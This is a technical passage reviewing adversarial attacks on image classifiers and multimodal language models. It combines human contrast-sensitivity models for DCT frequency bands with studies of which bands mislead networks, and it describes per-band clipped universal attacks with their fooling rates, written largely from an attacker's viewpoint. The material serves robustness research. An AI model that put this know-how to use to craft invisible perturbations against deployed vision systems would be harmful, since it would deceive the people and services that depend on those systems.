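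All of these thresholds are for luminance changes, in which red, green and blue change together. Ahumada and colleagues extend the model to colour by adding a red-green channel and a blue channel, and count an error as visible if it exceeds the threshold in any channel. For pattern (0,3) on the example monitor they describe, with a 40 cd/m² background and 16 by 16 blocks, the model's threshold is 1.4 grey levels for a change in green alone, 5.3 for red and 14.9 for blue. The luminance channel sets the limit in all three cases, and blue has the highest threshold because it adds very little to luminance. An attacker who uses one table of limits for all three colours leaves most of the perturbation budget in blue unused.

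Because people differ in which colours look equally bright to them, Ahumada and colleagues chose cautious colour thresholds that rise less steeply with frequency than experiments suggest.

### What happens when the viewer moves closer

Halving the viewing distance doubles $w$ and halves every frequency. At 30 cm, pattern (7,7) has 10.2 cycles per degree, and its threshold drops from 34 to about 6.4. A change exactly at the threshold at 60 cm is 5.4 times the threshold at 30 cm.

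The table gives the calculated amplitudes at threshold, in grey levels, with Deng and Karam's constants.

| Viewing distance | Frequency of (0,3), cycles per degree | Amplitude of (0,3) | Frequency of (7,7), cycles per degree | Amplitude of (7,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | 9.3 | 1.0 | 30.6 | 40.3 |
| 60 cm | 6.2 | 0.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| 45 cm | 4.6 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| 30 cm | 3.1 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 1.6 |

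The limit for the finest pattern, (7,7), changes by a factor of 25 between 90 and 30 cm, while the limit for (0,3) hardly changes. An attacker who wants both patterns to stay hidden at any distance from 30 to 60 cm has to use the lowest value in each column, which is 0.7 grey levels for (0,3) and 1.6 for (7,7). This shrinks the finest band's advantage from a factor of 12 to a little over 2.

These figures assume that peak sensitivity is the same at every distance. Watson and colleagues measured thresholds at 16 and 32 pixels per degree, which correspond closely to 30 and 60 cm on Deng and Karam's screen, and found slightly lower peak sensitivity at the nearer distance. With their fitted values, the threshold for (7,7) drops by a factor of about 3.8 rather than 5.4. Their fit at the nearer distance was relatively poor, so the exact factor is uncertain. With either factor, a perturbation just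 below the threshold at 60 cm is well above it at 30 cm.

### Why a fine pattern looks like plain grey

The optics of the eye spread light from each point of a screen slightly across the retina, and cells further along the visual system combine signals from neighbouring receptors. What a person sees at any point is therefore close to an average over a small area.

In a fine pattern, light and dark pixels lie side by side and cancel in this average. The row of pixel changes for the fine pattern (0,7), given at the beginning, is +1.6, −4.5, +6.8, −8.0, +8.0, −6.8, +4.5, −1.6. Averaging each pixel with the one to its right leaves no value larger than 1.5 in magnitude. The same step leaves parts of the smooth pattern (0,2) at the full 8 levels, because its dark stripe is several pixels wide. For (7,7), averaging over two-by-two squares of pixels removes more than 96% of the amplitude.

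Averaging over squares of pixels only crudely approximates the eye. At 60 cm, the pattern (7,7) is still much coarser than the finest detail people can resolve, so the eye weakens it without removing it. The formula therefore gives the pattern a high but finite threshold.

The cancelling also depends on the file being able to store both halves of the pattern. In an overexposed sky stored as pure white, the pixel values are 255 and can't go higher. If an attacker adds pattern (7,7) at its threshold, the file keeps only the darker half, and the sky becomes about 1.8 grey levels darker on average. Blurring doesn't hide a change in the average, which may show up as a faint edge where the block meets unaltered sky.

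### Why very coarse patterns are harder to use

The formula also gives high thresholds to very coarse patterns. For (0,1), which has a single half-cycle across the block, the limit is 12.2, or an amplitude of 2.2 grey levels, about three times the limit for (0,3). An attacker still has several reasons to avoid the coarsest bands.

Measurements of single blocks don't support such a high limit. Solomon's thresholds for patterns of one and three half-cycles were almost the same, but under the formula he would have needed about three times as much contrast to see the coarser one.

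A coarse pattern also gains higher frequencies when it repeats across an image. Pattern (0,1) is a ramp from light to dark. If neighbouring blocks hold the same ramp, the brightness jumps back at each border, every 8 pixels. Viewed from 60 cm, these jumps have a frequency of 4.1 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. An attacker can avoid them only by matching neighbouring blocks to each other or by using a transform of a larger area. The limits in the table treat each block separately.

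Coarse patterns, unlike fine ones, become easier to see as the viewer moves away. When the viewer steps back from 60 to 120 cm, pattern (0,1) rises from 2.1 to 4.1 cycles per degree, and the formula lowers its threshold from 12.2 to 4.2. Ahumada and colleagues knew that sensitivity to luminance patterns falls at low frequencies, but their 1993 model keeps the thresholds there flat, at the level of the most visible patterns, so that no new errors become visible as people move away.

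Finally, the eye's blur does not hide a broad change in brightness. Deng and Karam themselves write that people easily notice even small low-frequency perturbations from earlier attacks. The high limits in the top left corner of the table therefore come from a part of the curve that poorly predicts what people see in a whole image.

### What the picture underneath adds

The table of 64 limits applies to patterns on a mid-grey background. In *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, Watson (1993) adjusted the limits to suit each photograph. He wanted to compress each image as far as possible without visible damage, but an attacker can use the same equations to calculate how much perturbation a given block can hide.

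His rule for luminance masking uses the weight of the flat pattern, which is eight times the average grey level of the block. For a block at mid-grey, the weight is 1024. In block $k$, with the weight $c_{00k}$, the threshold becomes

$$t_k = t\left(\frac{c_{00k}}{1024}\right)^{0.649}$$

The threshold for (7,7) rises from 34 at mid-grey to 46 in a bright block with an average of 200, and drops to 14 in a dark block with an average of 32. A perturbation that uses the mid-grey limit everywhere would be about 2.5 times the threshold in the dark block. Watson notes that the rule exaggerates the change in very dark areas, so the real threshold there is probably somewhat higher. He also treats pixel values as proportional to luminance and leaves a fuller treatment of real screens for later work.

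For contrast masking, Watson took over the power law of Legge and Foley. If the photograph has the weight $c$ at the same position in the same block, the masked threshold is

$$m = \max\left(t,\; |c|^{0.7}\,t^{0.3}\right)$$

where $t$ is the threshold after the adjustment for brightness. Suppose $t$ is 10 and the photograph's own weight is 100. Then $100^{0.7}$ is 25.1 and $10^{0.3}$ is 2.0, and the masked threshold is about 50, five times the threshold on plain grey. If the photograph's weight is smaller than $t$, nothing changes.

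The exponent of 0.7 is probably too high for DCT patterns. Watson took it from the general literature on vision, before anyone had tested masking with these patterns. When Solomon and colleagues fitted the same rule to thresholds for DCT patterns, they got an exponent of 0.32, which gives a masked threshold of about 21 instead of 50 in the example. They tested only one observer, and other people's results could differ. Still, an attacker who relies on 0.7 may overestimate masked thresholds in textured areas by a factor of two or more.

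The rule's second weakness, which works in the attacker's favour, is that it counts only the photograph's weight at the same position. Watson (1994), in *Perceptual Optimization of DCT Color Quantization Matrices*, called the assumption that masking stays within one block, one frequency and one colour channel "undoubtedly wrong on all three counts", but kept it because it simplified the calculation and he expected the errors to be small.

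Solomon and colleagues replaced it with a rule in which every weight in the block can mask the others. The photograph's weight counts in full at the position of the added pattern and counts less at other positions:

$$g = \exp\left(-\frac{\pi\,d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the share of the weight that counts, $d$ is the distance between the two positions in the 8 by 8 grid, and $\sigma$ is 5.5 times the added pattern's distance from the top left corner, or 5.5 if that distance is below 1. For a fine pattern at (0,7), $\sigma$ is 38.5, so content at (0,3) counts for 97% of its strength. For a coarse pattern at (0,1), content at (0,7) counts for only 2%. In this fit, which uses an exponent of 0.40, coarse texture hides fine changes well, but fine texture hardly hides coarse changes.

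That asymmetry matters for the finest bands because photographs tend to have little content at positions such as (7,7), where masking on mid-grey starts only above a weight of 34 under Watson's rule. If the broader rule is right, strong stripes or edges of medium width in the same block would also raise the threshold there. The evidence again comes from a single observer's thresholds for a few pairs of patterns.

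### Many small changes add up

To estimate how visible thousands of changes are together, Watson divides each change $e$ by its masked threshold $m$ and calls the result its size in just-noticeable differences. For each frequency band, he then combines these over all blocks:

$$p = \left(\sum_k \left|\frac{e_k}{m_k}\right|^{4}\right)^{1/4}$$

With an exponent of 1, the changes would add up, while with a very large exponent, only the biggest change would count. The value of 4 is in between and comes from experiments in which people looked for several faint patterns at the same time.

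Suppose an attacker changes one band in all 784 blocks of an image, each time by half the threshold. One half to the fourth power is 0.0625, and 784 times that is 49. The fourth root of 49 is about 2.6, so the model predicts a total perturbation of 2.6 times the threshold. To keep the total within the threshold, each change could be at most about 19% of its own threshold. Watson's *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* gives a range of 3 to 4 for the exponent, based on experiments, and an exponent of 3 would raise the total to 4.6 times the threshold.

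Peterson, Ahumada and Watson tested this kind of pooling on people in *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*. They showed a DCT pattern in one block, or in a square of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 blocks where each block had a random amplitude. The fourth-root rule predicts that the threshold drops by a factor of 1.41 from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 blocks, but it dropped by only 1.19. The rule predicts a slight rise from one block to 3 by 3, because the random amplitudes make the average change weaker, but the threshold dropped by a factor of 1.14.

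The rule was roughly right over the whole range because its two errors partly cancelled. But the largest square was only about 1.3 degrees wide, while a 224-pixel image at 33 pixels per degree is nearly 7 degrees wide. Peterson and colleagues suggest that pooling weakened in the larger square because vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze. The same effect would make the figure of 2.6 for a whole image too high, though their experiment does not show by how much.

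Masking raises the amount of error a band can hide, while pooling lowers it. Watson calculated their combined effect for one standard test photograph, a portrait of 256 by 256 pixels, by finding how coarse the rounding steps could be with the pooled error in each band held at one threshold and both kinds of masking included. For 60 of the 64 positions, the steps had to be between 14% and 32% of the size that the single thresholds alone would have allowed. Pooling therefore outweighed masking in this image, even with the generous masking exponent of 0.7.

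This calculation may count the effect of pooling over blocks twice. Watson's starting thresholds come from the older formula, and the comparison with the 1993 revision shows that its limits for bands such as (0,3) are already about as strict as those for a whole image. If those limits already include the pooling, applying it again makes them too strict, and a perturbation at half of Deng and Karam's threshold in one such band might stay hidden.

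This reprieve doesn't apply to perturbations that use many bands, because the formula treats each of the 64 positions as if it were the only one that changed. Watson made the same simplification by using only the worst band, although he thought the true exponent for pooling across frequencies was probably also around 4. With that exponent, 64 bands exactly at their thresholds would together reach 2.8 thresholds, even without pooling over blocks. With block pooling added, changes of half a threshold in every band and every block would reach 7.5 thresholds.

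There is little evidence from human observers for the complete model. In 1993 Watson called the link between his pooled error and perceived quality "only a conjecture". A year later he reported tests with ten greyscale images, in which the default JPEG tables needed on average 39% more data than his own to produce images with no visible loss. This supports his way of dividing a visible error among the bands. It is weaker evidence for the absolute level at which a perturbation becomes invisible, which an attacker needs to know.

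Whichever constants are right, a perturbation can still be visible when each weight is below its own threshold. The limits therefore have to be set together, and an attack that changes more bands and blocks has to change each of them less.

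## Measurements of which bands mislead neural networks

The limits calculated so far concern only the eye, and an attacker also needs to know which bands mislead the network. Much of the research on this uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger images, which networks often process at 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

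### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how often perturbations at each frequency make a network fail, and mapped the results. They split each whole image into waves with the Fourier transform, which works much like the DCT.

To get one point of the map, they take a single wave pattern $U_{i,j}$, where $i$ and $j$ set its frequency and direction. They scale it to a fixed strength $v$ and add it to every test image $X$, with a sign $r$ of +1 or −1 chosen at random:

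$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The network classifies the altered images, and the share it gets wrong sets the colour of the point $(i,j)$. The researchers repeat this for every wave to fill the map, which has the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges. The strength $v$, the Euclidean size of the change, is the same for every wave, so differences between points come only from frequency and direction.

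Networks with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the ImageNet map shows only waves with up to 31 cycles across the image in each direction. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 0.14 cycles per pixel, or 4.6 cycles per degree on the desktop screen with 33 pixels per degree. This limit is near the frequencies people see best, so the map doesn't show whether an attacker could use finer patterns, which are harder to see. The CIFAR-10 map includes fine patterns, but in tiny images.

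Yin and colleagues also used strong waves, with $v = 15.7$ for ImageNet and $v = 4$ for CIFAR-10, on pixel values between 0 and 1. If $v$ applies to each colour channel separately, as their definition implies, the waves had amplitudes of about 25 grey levels for ImageNet and 45 for CIFAR-10. Deng and Karam's constants give a limit of at most 8.6 grey levels for any pattern at 60 cm. Most viewers would see such waves, and a network might respond differently to much weaker ones.

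In another experiment, Yin and colleagues removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on the result. It classified more than 50% of the images correctly, although the remaining detail was so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to show it in print. Fine detail that people barely notice can therefore carry a lot of information about what a photograph shows. The experiment doesn't measure how much a network trained on ordinary photographs uses this detail, because this network had nothing else to learn from.

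### Attacks confined to low frequencies

In 2018, the usual view was that adversarial perturbations consist of fine noise. Guo, Frank and Weinberger wrote in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) that existing attacks made almost only high-frequency changes, and asked whether coarse patterns would also mislead networks.

They first added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often the label changed. The noise was either unrestricted or confined to the lowest rows and columns of the DCT of the whole image. At equal strength, unrestricted noise changed the fewest labels. Noise in the lowest eighth of the rows and columns changed the most, although it used only one in 64 of the DCT weights. For a 224-pixel image, these patterns reach 0.0625 cycles per pixel, or about 2 cycles per degree on the desktop screen, a frequency people see well.

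Random noise is a poor attack, however, and the result changed with a white-box attack, in which the attacker can compute the network's gradients. The table shows how this attack performed under the same restriction. The errors in grey levels are calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Rows and columns available | Weights available | Success rate | Typical error, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
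| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

Restricting the attack to coarse, low-frequency patterns helped attackers who had to search by trial and error, but for attackers who could use the network's gradients, it only made the necessary change larger. In the boundary attack, which needs only the network's final label, the attacker starts from a misclassified image of random noise and gradually moves it towards the original, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. This took a median of 1,128 queries to the network with low-frequency steps, compared with 4,020 with unrestricted steps.

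Guo and colleagues called the resulting images imperceptibly different, which they defined as a mean squared error of 0.001 or less. That corresponds to a typical error of 8 grey levels. For coarse patterns, this error is several times the single-block limit in Deng and Karam's model, so people would probably see it on plain areas. Guo and colleagues did not test whether observers could see the difference.

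Their results did not show whether the search became easier because the patterns were coarse or because there were fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues settled this by comparing four masks that each keep the same number of DCT weights. The table describes the masks when they keep 18% of the weights. Its frequencies are calculated for the desktop screen and refer to the direction in which a pattern varies faster.

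| Mask | Weights it keeps | Cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lowest rows and columns | 0 to 7 |
| Middle | A strip between equal numbers of lower and higher weights | 10.5 to 12.7 |
| High | The outermost tenth of the rows and columns | 14.9 to 16.5 |
| Random | Rows and columns drawn at random | 0 to 16.5 |

The attacks used 1,000 images and a pixel budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. The low mask worked better than the other three in every setting, so the advantage came from the coarse patterns. This is discouraging for hiding perturbations, because people see the patterns in the middle and high masks less well. But every mask had the same pixel budget, and an attacker who limited visibility instead could make the fine patterns stronger.

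Low-frequency attacks beat unrestricted ones mainly when the target had a defence. The main defence was adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The four best entries in a 2017 competition also processed each image before classifying it, for example by removing noise, but this added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Against an undefended network, low-frequency attacks did worse than unrestricted ones. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies also did not help them transfer from one undefended network to another.

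Sharma and colleagues could see these coarse perturbations at 16/255. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues later described low-frequency perturbations of larger images as imperceptible, but they used a budget of 4/255 for those images, so the two judgements don't necessarily conflict. Both teams judged visibility by eye. A change of four grey levels is still above the calculated visibility threshold for a single block of coarse stripes on plain grey, though texture may hide it.

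### The dispute over high frequencies

The claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency can mean that standard attacks produce fine patterns, or that networks are vulnerable only to fine patterns. Yin and colleagues tested the first meaning with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so the perturbations contain proportionally more fine detail than photographs do. Yin and colleagues call them high-frequency only in this relative sense.

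Yin and colleagues reject the second claim because their heat maps show errors at nearly every frequency. An attacker who searches for low-frequency perturbations should find them, as Guo and colleagues had. Yin and colleagues also warn that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on how the attacker constructs it, so the perturbations from one attack can't show where a network is vulnerable in general.

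Maiya and colleagues argued that much of the disagreement came from the choice of images. They computed how strongly the network's output depends on each DCT weight of the perturbation and averaged this over many images. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 responded most strongly to high frequencies, while networks trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, responded most strongly to low and middle frequencies.

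A second experiment left out bands during training. Removing 90% of the weights in the lowest quarter of the bands reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had almost no effect on accuracy for TinyImageNet or ImageNet. This shows only which bands a network needs for learning, so it doesn't rule out attacks in the highest bands.

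Part of the difference could arise because "high-frequency" means different things for images of different sizes. A wave with 12 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image has 0.375 cycles per pixel, which is close to the finest detail the file can hold. The same 12 cycles across a 224-pixel image are only 0.054 cycles per pixel. If a dog's outline fills both images, its features fall into a high band in the CIFAR-10 image and a low band in the larger one. Sharma and colleagues found that an attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all frequencies, but only 26.5% when it was limited to the four lowest rows and columns of frequencies. Their explanation was similar, as they thought such small images lacked a rich range of frequencies. Maiya and colleagues, however, repeated their measurement on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and concluded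 that image size does not explain the difference.

They also found similar trends in two network designs and attributed the pattern to the data alone. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of a network's gradient. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the training method and the network's design as well as the data. They could also shift the sensitivity by adding a penalty during training. An attacker who finds a weak band in one network therefore can't assume that another has the same weakness.

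In the 2024 wavelet study, *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, researchers tried to locate perturbations more precisely by splitting original and attacked images into eight frequency bands. They computed the cosine similarity between the two versions of each band, which is 1 if they match, and took low similarity as a sign of large perturbations. Averaged over three image collections, four networks and two attacks, the similarity was 0.9996 in the lowest band, 0.77 in the highest and 0.65 in a band from the finer part of the low frequencies.

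But this measure depends on how much of the photograph lies in each band. The lowest band holds most of the image's strength, so even a large change there barely lowers the similarity, while a small change in a nearly empty band lowers it a lot. The researchers' own experiment shows the problem, because an attack confined to the lowest band succeeded on 95.5% of images, while one confined to the band with the lowest similarity succeeded on 63.7%. An attack on three bands together reached 99.5%. These figures match the study's results for CIFAR-10, so they may not hold for larger images. The abstract also describes the main finding as fine parts of low bands, while the conclusion describes it as coarse parts of high bands. The attack results are the more useful evidence, and they again point to the coarsest band.

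### What adversarial training does to each band

Adversarial training changes which bands mislead a network, but studies disagree about how. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that it greatly reduced errors from high-frequency waves but slightly increased errors from the lowest-frequency ones. They confirmed the increase with very strong random noise, limited to about one cycle across the image and with a typical size of 64 grey levels in each colour channel. The adversarially trained network's error rate on these noisy images was more than twice the ordinary network's.

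Results were similar for natural disturbances. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy in simulated fog, which adds mostly gradual changes in brightness, from 90% to 73%. It raised accuracy under impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, from 54% to 69%. Some of the loss in fog was not specific to low frequencies, because accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 96% to 87%.

Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse structure. A network loses little by ignoring fine detail, since photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, but it can't ignore coarse structure so easily.

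The ImageNet results are different.

| Study | Images | Disturbance | Effect of adversarial training at low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Strong waves and random noise | More errors at the very lowest frequencies |
| Sharma and colleagues | ImageNet | Optimised attack, up to 16 or 32 grey levels | Little or no protection |
| Maiya and colleagues | ImageNet | Optimised attack, up to 4 grey levels | Some protection, as in all other bands |

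The three studies used different perturbation budgets and forms of adversarial training, and a defence that works against changes of 4 grey levels can fail at 16. In all three, however, adversarial training protected against fine perturbations. Hiding perturbations in fine detail, which the eye sees poorly, is therefore least effective against networks with this defence.

Developers can also train networks against particular bands. For each image collection, Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks, each against perturbations in a single DCT position. The networks resisted attacks in the band they had trained on. Networks trained on middle and high bands also resisted attacks in a fairly broad range of other bands, more so than those trained on low bands. The bands were not strictly separated, because under the pixel budget the attack uses only the sign of each change, which adds some higher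 frequencies.

The success of low-frequency training is compatible with Yin and colleagues' results, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. A network's response to one wave at a time therefore doesn't always predict its response to a realistic change made of similar frequencies. An adversarial perturbation is also a mixture of many waves, so attackers who choose bands from a heat map face the same uncertainty.

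### Multimodal language models

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured contrast sensitivity in eight openly available models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Much as in laboratory tests on people, they showed each model images of random noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies, varied the contrast and asked whether the image contained a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered yes half the time.

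The correlation between the models' sensitivity curves and a standard human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies, where an attacker would hope to find such a difference.

The method has weaknesses as a comparison with people. A model that tends to answer yes gets a lower threshold, which a forced choice would have prevented. The researchers used 25 versions of the question, and in some models small changes in wording altered the result considerably. The frequency scale is also an assumption. A model receives pixels and has no viewing distance, so the researchers assigned 64 pixels per degree. If a model's sensitivity peaks at 8 cycles per degree on their scale, the peak would be at 4.1 on the desktop screen, which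 has 33 pixels per degree.

To test whether the curves predict mistakes, the researchers added noise to photographs from ten ImageNet classes and showed them to two of the models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. They added the noise in one band at a time, with the same average pixel error in every band. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies where each model was most sensitive. Removing bands gave the same pattern, with smaller losses. The noise was random, although Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call it adversarial, and an optimised attack might find weaknesses in bands where random noise does little. Two models from one family are also a small sample. All eight models have only 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

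They also tested two models that match images to captions, CLIP and SigLIP 2, by checking which of two captions fitted each noise image better. Both had much flatter and higher curves than the multimodal language models. Human sensitivity falls steeply towards fine detail, so a model with a flat curve would detect some bands more easily than people do.

The strength of each wave may matter less to these models than the position of its light and dark stripes. *Forbid Your Attention* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined the positions of the waves (their phase) from one image with their strengths (their amplitude) from another. In 86% to 89% of cases, four multimodal models answered according to the image that supplied the phase. The experiment did not compare frequency bands, but it suggests that two perturbations that match in strength in every band can differ greatly in their effect.

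### Bands that people see but do not use

People can see a far wider range of spatial frequencies than they need to recognise an object. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) used critical band masking to measure which frequencies they rely on. The researchers added noise in one frequency band at a time and recorded how much worse people became at recognising objects in photographs. Noise impairs recognition only in the bands it depends on, which together form the recognition channel.

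For people, the channel was one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier studies had found the same width for letters and striped patterns. The networks' channel was more than two octaves wide. In a hypothetical case where both channels began at 2 cycles per degree, the human channel would end at 4 and the networks' would extend beyond 8. Noise at 7 cycles per degree would then disturb the networks but leave human recognition mostly intact.

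That noise would still be visible, because people's contrast sensitivity at 7 cycles per degree is not far below its peak. They would see stripes or grain over the picture but still name the object easily. A band outside the recognition channel is therefore useful for misleading a network while keeping the image recognisable, as in a CAPTCHA, but hiding the change requires a band where the visibility threshold is high. Testing whether people can name the object doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of band.

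Adversarial training made the networks' channel even wider, although developers often use it to make networks more robust. Among adversarially trained networks, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. The researchers suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, but their evidence is correlational, and they do not claim to have shown that narrowing the channel would protect a network.

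### Choosing a band by both measures

The frequency bands that people see least well are not necessarily the ones where networks are most vulnerable. In several of the ImageNet experiments, networks were most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, which people see well. A band where the network is only moderately sensitive can still be the best choice if people are much less sensitive there. The choice depends on the change needed to mislead the network divided by the change people can just see. If this ratio is below 1, the perturbation could mislead the network while staying below the threshold of visibility.

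The experiments above do not give this ratio because they mostly compare error rates at one fixed strength, while the ratio requires the smallest change in each band that misleads the network. Suppose a network is misled by a change of 2 grey levels in the coarser pattern (0,3) or 10 in the finer pattern (7,7). With Deng and Karam's thresholds for a viewing distance of 60 cm, these changes are 2.9 and 1.2 times the visible amount, so the finer pattern is better for the attack. At 30 cm, the ratios are 2.0 and about 6, so the coarser pattern is better. The best band for an attack can therefore depend on viewing distance.

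## Attack experiments with a fixed limit for each band

An attacker can take one limit per band from a visibility model, search for the most damaging perturbation within those limits, and count the images on which it fools the network. This doesn't require measuring in advance how strongly each band misleads the network. Researchers ran the main experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2023, mostly on image classifiers such as VGG and ResNet that are now more than ten years old, so fooling rates may be different for current networks.

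### Clipping each weight to its own limit

The search works like projected gradient descent, except that the attacker moves DCT weights instead of pixels. Write the 64 pixels of a block as a vector $x$ and the 64 cosine patterns as the columns of a matrix $C$. The weights are then $X = C^{T}x$, and the pixels are $x = CX$. If $J$ is the network's error, the chain rule gives its gradient for the weights:

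$$\nabla_X J = C^{T}\,\nabla_x J$$

The attacker only has to apply the DCT to the ordinary pixel gradient. Deng and Karam place the transform in front of the network as an extra layer with fixed values, so standard software computes the gradient back to the weights.

After each step, the attacker cuts every weight back to the limit of its band:

$$\delta_k(b) \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\delta_k(b),\,-\lambda\,t(b)),\;\lambda\,t(b)\big)$$

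Here $\delta_k(b)$ is the change to the weight at position $b$ in block $k$, $t(b)$ is the visibility threshold for that position, and $\lambda$ is the tolerance, the number of thresholds by which the attacker lets a weight change. The attacker then turns the weights back into pixels, adds them to the image, runs the network again and repeats. Setting a band's limit to zero keeps the perturbation out of that band. Wavelet coefficients can replace DCT weights.

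Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and a step takes both the weight at (0,3) and the weight at (7,7) to 40. Under Deng and Karam's thresholds, the limits are 7.8 and 68.8, so the attacker cuts the first weight to 7.8 and leaves the second alone. Clipping a weight doesn't affect any other band, whereas clipping pixels flattens the peaks of a pattern and so adds frequencies the attacker may have wanted to avoid.

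A universal perturbation needs fixed limits like these. The attacker can't rely on contrast masking, so the limits have to be low enough to keep the perturbation hidden even in a clear sky.

### Which bands did the work

Deng and Karam started from the standard universal attack of the time. It goes through a set of training images and, for each one, finds a small extra change that pushes the image into another class. It adds up these changes and clips the running total to 10 grey levels per pixel. Deng and Karam kept this procedure but clipped the DCT weights instead of the pixel values. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images.

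They sorted the 64 positions into three regions by the sum of the two half-cycle numbers. The table shows what each region contains. The frequencies are for their viewing distance of 60 cm, and the last column gives the calculated root-mean-square change if every weight in the region were at its limit of twice the threshold.

| Region | Sum of half-cycles | Positions | Cycles per degree | Change at the limits, grey levels |
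|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 3 | 10 | 0 to 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Middle | 4 to 10 | 44 | 5.8 to 15.7 | 13.7 |
| High | 11 to 14 | 10 | 16.1 to 20.4 | 17.9 |

The middle region is by far the largest, and changes to some of its frequencies are easier to see than changes to others. It includes (1,3), which has the lowest limit of all 64 positions.

On ResNet50, the pixel-limited attack had a fooling rate of 84.2%. Attacks on the middle region alone reached 84.9%, those on the middle and high regions together 91.7%, and those on all 64 positions 93.6%. The next table gives the fooling rates, in percent, for all six networks.

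| Perturbation | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 | GoogLeNet | Inception3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit of 10 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| Middle | 86.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.8 | 60.9 |
| Middle and high | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 71.3 |
| All bands | 93.5 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 82.7 |

On its own, the middle region beat both the low and the high region by a wide margin. So the least visible bands are not the strongest for an attack, even when the attacker is allowed to change them much more. The high region had the larger allowance for total change, so its weakness isn't due to a lack of amplitude. It may be weaker because it has only 10 positions, compared with 44 in the middle region, which gives the search fewer patterns to combine. The network may also respond less to very fine detail. This comparison can't separate the two explanations,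 but the earlier measurements on ImageNet networks suggest that both play a part.

The weights also support this conclusion. In the perturbation that used all bands, many weights at (0,0) and (0,3) were exactly at their limits. At higher frequencies, fewer weights reached the limit and more stayed near zero. Deng and Karam infer that the search would have pushed the low-band weights further if the thresholds had been higher, but was more likely to find its best values within the limits in the middle and high bands. If so, loosening the limits for the finest patterns would do little to strengthen the attack.

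Including the low bands raises the fooling rate on the network for which the attacker computed the perturbation, by 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points on five of the networks and by 11.4 on Inception3. It doesn't help when the perturbation has to transfer to another network. The first five networks in the table form 20 pairs in which the perturbation is computed for one network and tested on a different one. The average fooling rate over these pairs is 50.0% with the pixel limit, 55.8% for the middle region, 60.5% for middle and high, and 59.2% for all bands. On this evidence, an attacker who doesn't know the target can leave out the coarsest patterns without lowering the average fooling rate, and doing so removes the ones that Deng and Karam saw as colour patches on plain backgrounds.

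On GoogLeNet, an attack that generates universal perturbations with a neural network outperformed the all-band perturbation, reaching 90.4% against 85.8%. Deng and Karam also tested the all-band perturbation on three networks with a defence designed against universal attacks. It lowered the accuracy of VGG16 from 66.3% to 51.1%, but that of ResNet152 only from 79.0% to 74.2%. That test did not include the less visible versions.

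### What a limit of twice the threshold means

Deng and Karam describe their limits as just-noticeable differences, but their experiments used twice the modelled threshold in every band. If the model is right, a single weight at its limit is already visible on plain grey, and many weights together are more visible. Under the fourth-power rule for pooling across frequencies, the 54 positions of the middle and high regions at their limits would together reach 5.4 times the threshold, without counting the number of blocks. The real figure is lower because many of the fine weights stayed well below their limits, and texture in a photograph can hide part of the rest.

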